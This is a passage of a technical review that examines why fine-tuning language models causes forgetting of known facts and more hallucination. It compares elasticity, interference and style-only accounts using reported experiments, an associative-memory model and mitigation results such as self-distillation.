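The experiments test two consequences. The first, resistance, is that tuning should be easier to undo than to continue. Ji and colleagues tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The same result would appear if the answers of earlier checkpoints were easier to predict, which they may be.

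The second consequence is rebound: a more heavily tuned model should revert faster. The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models tuned on more examples in the first round scored higher at first but fell faster, and the decline then levelled off. Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

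The TinyLlama result suggests that the length of pretraining affects how long tuned behaviour lasts. This could reflect a pull back towards the base model, but it could also reflect greater sensitivity. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to any change, so they would move quickly in whatever direction new data pushed them. Because the reverse training pushed against the earlier tuning, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

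None of these experiments measures hallucination. TruthfulQA appears only as training data, and the scores measure sentiment and safety. Ji and colleagues say the main limit of their theory is its assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts. Because of the cost, they did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, and they leave open how much data a model needs before elasticity appears.

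A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), comes slightly closer to measuring factual errors. It further tuned chat models on harmless instruction data. Examples with large gradients, which call for large weight changes, moved the models' output probabilities closer to those of the base model than examples with moderate gradients did. In a separate comparison, models tuned on the examples with the smallest gradients scored 4 to 8 points higher on TruthfulQA than those tuned on examples with moderate gradients. But the examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, so the models may have moved towards their bases partly because they learned to answer briefly. TruthfulQA also covers common misconceptions rather than facts in general.

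### New facts that resemble old ones

The interference account makes the most direct predictions about factual errors. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used the SLiCK test to find 8,000 facts that Qwen 2.5 1.5B reliably recalled and 8,000 that it could not recall. They fine-tuned the model on both sets and tested it on other facts that it had reliably recalled.

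Accuracy on those test facts reached 93% within two passes over the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with final accuracy 11 to 12 points lower when the training data included unknown facts.

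Three explanations seemed possible. The model might learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, it might run out of room for facts, or new facts might damage only those stored facts that have similar internal representations. To distinguish between these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question format, answer type and number of facts were the same for both kinds of name.

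The model learned all the new facts in every case. With a million place-like names, it lost 39 points on facts it had known, but with a million identifiers it lost only about 4. A lack of capacity alone would cause losses in both cases, as would a general tendency to guess, if it were strong enough to override known answers.

The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each place-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. The table shows the results of training on 10,000 new facts about each kind of name.

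| Invented name | Similarity to real cities in the base model | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Place-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Place-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. This is strong evidence that resemblance to stored subjects matters, though it comes from one small model and one type of question.

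These results don't rule out the habit of guessing as a cause of other hallucinations. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model knew the answer beforehand, whereas Kang and colleagues studied blind guesses on questions the model could never answer. Interference reduces the share of questions a model can answer, and a habit of guessing reduces how often it declines the ones it can't. Both could happen in the same fine-tuning run.

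### The associative-memory model

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject x has a key k_x, the list of numbers by which the network represents it, and each answer y has an output direction u_y. The memory is a matrix W that adds up one product for each stored fact, and the score of answer y for subject x is

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x.

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new subject j with answer a also changes the score of answer y for a stored subject h, by

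η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer directions weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are dot products. The first dot product depends only on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys.

Suppose the base model's scores for Milan are 5 for Italy and 4 for Greece, a lead of 1 for the correct answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score for Greece by 1.5 relative to Italy for Bergadena. If Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.71, Greece also gains 0.71 × 1.5, or about 1.07, for Milan, and the model now puts Milan in Greece. An identifier with an overlap of 0.45 would add only about 0.68, so Italy would stay ahead. If Italy had started with a lead of 1.5, the model would still have put Milan in Italy in both cases.

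A single new fact would rarely do this much damage, but thousands of small pushes can add up. For M new facts, the approximate result is

Pr(forget h) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))), where S = M × (mean squared overlap).

g is a decreasing function, m is the correct answer's lead before fine-tuning, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. Forgetting is therefore more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger lead.

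Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and a rough calculation supports their caution. The calculation assumes that every stored fact has the same lead and that g is the tail of a bell curve, with the lead set so that 10,000 identifiers cause a loss of 2.1%. The formula then gives a loss of about 10% for 10,000 place-like names, close to the measured 10.3 points, but about 42% for a million identifiers, ten times the measured loss. The similarity score of 0.45 must therefore overstate how much a very large number of identifiers disturbs stored cities.

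### Why the damage depends on the base model

The overlaps and the leads both exist before fine-tuning, so they are properties of the base model. Two bases could lack the same share of facts in an instruction dataset and still be damaged by different amounts, because one represents the new subjects as more similar to familiar ones or stores its existing facts less firmly. In the mismatch formula, the harm from unfamiliar facts (k) would then depend on both the base and the dataset, so the two would interact even if the share of unfamiliar facts never varied.

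Facts that a base model knows less firmly seem more vulnerable to fine-tuning. After tuning on the mixture of known and unknown facts, Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly with only some prompts, compared with 13 on facts it knew well. Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen lost 18 to 19 points on the less firmly known facts.

Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B only on well-known facts cut its accuracy on very weakly known facts from about 16% to 5%, while training it on the mixture left that accuracy at about 14%.

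The probability that a base model assigns to a keyword in a new text also predicts the side effects of training on that text. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on one odd text at a time. After training on a text that said people associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The spread was greater when the keyword's initial probability was lower, and it was small when that probability was above about 1 in 1,000. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, so the same sentence could affect two base models differently if one assigned its keyword a lower probability.

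When the texts were rewritten to introduce the surprising idea gradually, the keyword's typical spread to other contexts fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. This suggests that surprise helps cause the spread as well as predicting it, though the rewriting also changed the texts in other ways. The mechanism may differ between models. In PaLM 2, the keyword spread at a pace that matched the model's memorization of the text, but Gemma and Llama showed no such link.

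Kaplan and colleagues measured overlap in only one base model. Nobody has yet shown that a difference in overlap between two base models predicts which one will forget more.

### Facts that come back

A fact that disappears from a model's answers may still be in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with a different set of possible answers for each group. They then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers only from B's set. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both sets, recall of the facts about A and B declined slowly from the start.

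In their explanation, each key has a part μ that all subjects share and a part e of its own:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e.

If all the new answers belong to one set, early training pushes every stored fact towards that set through the shared part. The model can then no longer produce the old facts, but it has not erased them, because they keep their positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared push interferes with answering them correctly, so further training removes it and the model can produce the old facts again. The lasting loss comes from changes specific to each fact, which keep building up throughout training.

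This could explain why a million identifiers do so little damage. If much of their overlap with real cities is the part that all subjects share, it would cause a shift that training can later reverse. This is speculative, because Kaplan and colleagues did not separate the shared part from the rest.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, which has ordinary pretraining. Its recall of old facts fell and then recovered when they taught it random facts about invented people, but never recovered when they taught it the makers of real products. This may be because the type of product hints at its maker, so the weight change shared by the new facts stays useful. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

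Much of the early loss in OLMo 2 was therefore a loss of access to facts. The small model that Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on new biographies may also have kept more facts than its collapse suggested. But users can't get a fact from a model that can't produce it, whether or not the weights still store it, and the model may invent an answer instead.

The two studies differ on whether the new answers matter. Kaplan and colleagues found that training on a million place-like names caused a drop of 38 to 41 points, and training on a million identifiers a drop of about 4, whether the answers were real countries, invented ones or random labels. In Palit and colleagues' small transformer, the choice of answers determined whether recall of the old facts collapsed and recovered or declined steadily. These results may not conflict, because Kaplan and colleagues compared drops after training, while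 Palit and colleagues tracked recall throughout.

### Ways to limit the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tested two main remedies. One is to train only the attention layers and freeze the rest, which suits developers who want a model to learn a task without any new facts. The other is self-distillation. The model first makes one pass over known facts to learn the format, and the researchers keep a frozen copy of it as a teacher. Training then continues on all the data with a modified loss,

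L = L_task + λ × KL(teacher ‖ model),

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
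| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Attention-only training protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation prevents most of the loss of old facts while letting the model learn almost as many new ones as ordinary training. The paper is inconsistent about attention-only training. An appendix describes it as insufficient and recommends training just one part of each attention layer, but in the published results, attention-only training protects old facts at least as well as training any one part.

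The LoRA result also qualifies the finding that LoRA teaches only style. In this experiment, LoRA learned nearly all the new facts and lost almost 10 points from the 93% peak. Ghosh and colleagues used a lower rank and only three passes over the data, so their LoRA models may have preserved more knowledge because they learned less.

The penalty in self-distillation works only if it covers the teacher's most likely tokens. In a test with 10,000 place-like names, the model lost about 3 points when the penalty covered only the top 76 tokens, and about 10 points when it covered 76 random tokens or there was no penalty. Penalizing the size of the weight changes did no better. This fits the interference account, in which a model forgets Milan's country because the scores of other plausible countries have risen.

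Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which mix facts with ordinary instructions. The second column below shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers, and the third shows accuracy on 229 facts that the base model knew.

| Training | Answers preferred | Known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
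| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues report a loss of 7.4 points from ordinary fine-tuning, but they measure it from 86.9%, the highest score any run reached. Measured from the base model's score, the loss is only about six questions. The model reached its highest score after three passes and had fallen below its starting score after two more, so stopping earlier might have worked as well as either remedy. The Alpaca results agree with the controlled experiment but are much weaker evidence.

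### Telling the accounts apart

Elasticity is mainly about how long tuned behaviour lasts, while the other two accounts are about what happens to the base model's knowledge. The three accounts still differ on which properties of a base model should matter and which results would count against them.

| Account | Most important property of the base model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Style-only | How much it knows | Known facts that no prompt or internal edit can recover |
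| Elasticity | Amount of pretraining relative to tuning | Further neutral training that doesn't move a tuned model towards its base |
| Interference | Overlap between new and known subjects, and how firmly it holds known facts | Equal damage from similar and dissimilar new facts |

A strict style-only account can't easily explain why place-like names did so much more damage than identifiers, since both datasets taught the same answer format. But the heaviest losses came from training for many passes on thousands of unknown facts, so the account may be roughly right for a light run like LIMA's, with 1,000 examples and few new facts, and wrong for heavier training on specialized material.

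Elasticity doesn't explain the contrast between names and identifiers either, because the two datasets had the same number of facts. The theorem concerns a model's average fit to its whole pretraining corpus. That average could change very little even if the model lost many facts about cities.

A harder question for all three accounts is whether lost facts can be recovered. If a different prompt restores them, or if removing one direction from the weight update does, the style-only account is right that the knowledge survives, even though the chat model hallucinates more. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model until it no longer outputs some facts, then trying many prompts and internal edits to recover them. They should also allow "I don't know" as an answer, to see whether the model gives that or a false answer in place of a lost fact.

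To separate elasticity from interference, researchers could tune each checkpoint from one pretraining run separately on two sets of new facts. The sets would be the same size and equally unfamiliar, but one would overlap much more with facts the checkpoints have already learned. The interference account predicts that the set with greater overlap will cause more forgetting at every checkpoint. The elasticity account does not predict a difference between the sets, but it does predict that later checkpoints will revert faster when trained further on unrelated text.

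The interference account also makes a prediction about different base models, which researchers could test with little compute because measuring overlap requires no fine-tuning. They could look for two sets of new facts, one that overlaps more with the facts stored in the first model and one that overlaps more with those stored in the second. If the two models' existing facts are equally hard to overwrite, each model should forget more after training on the set closer to its own stored facts.
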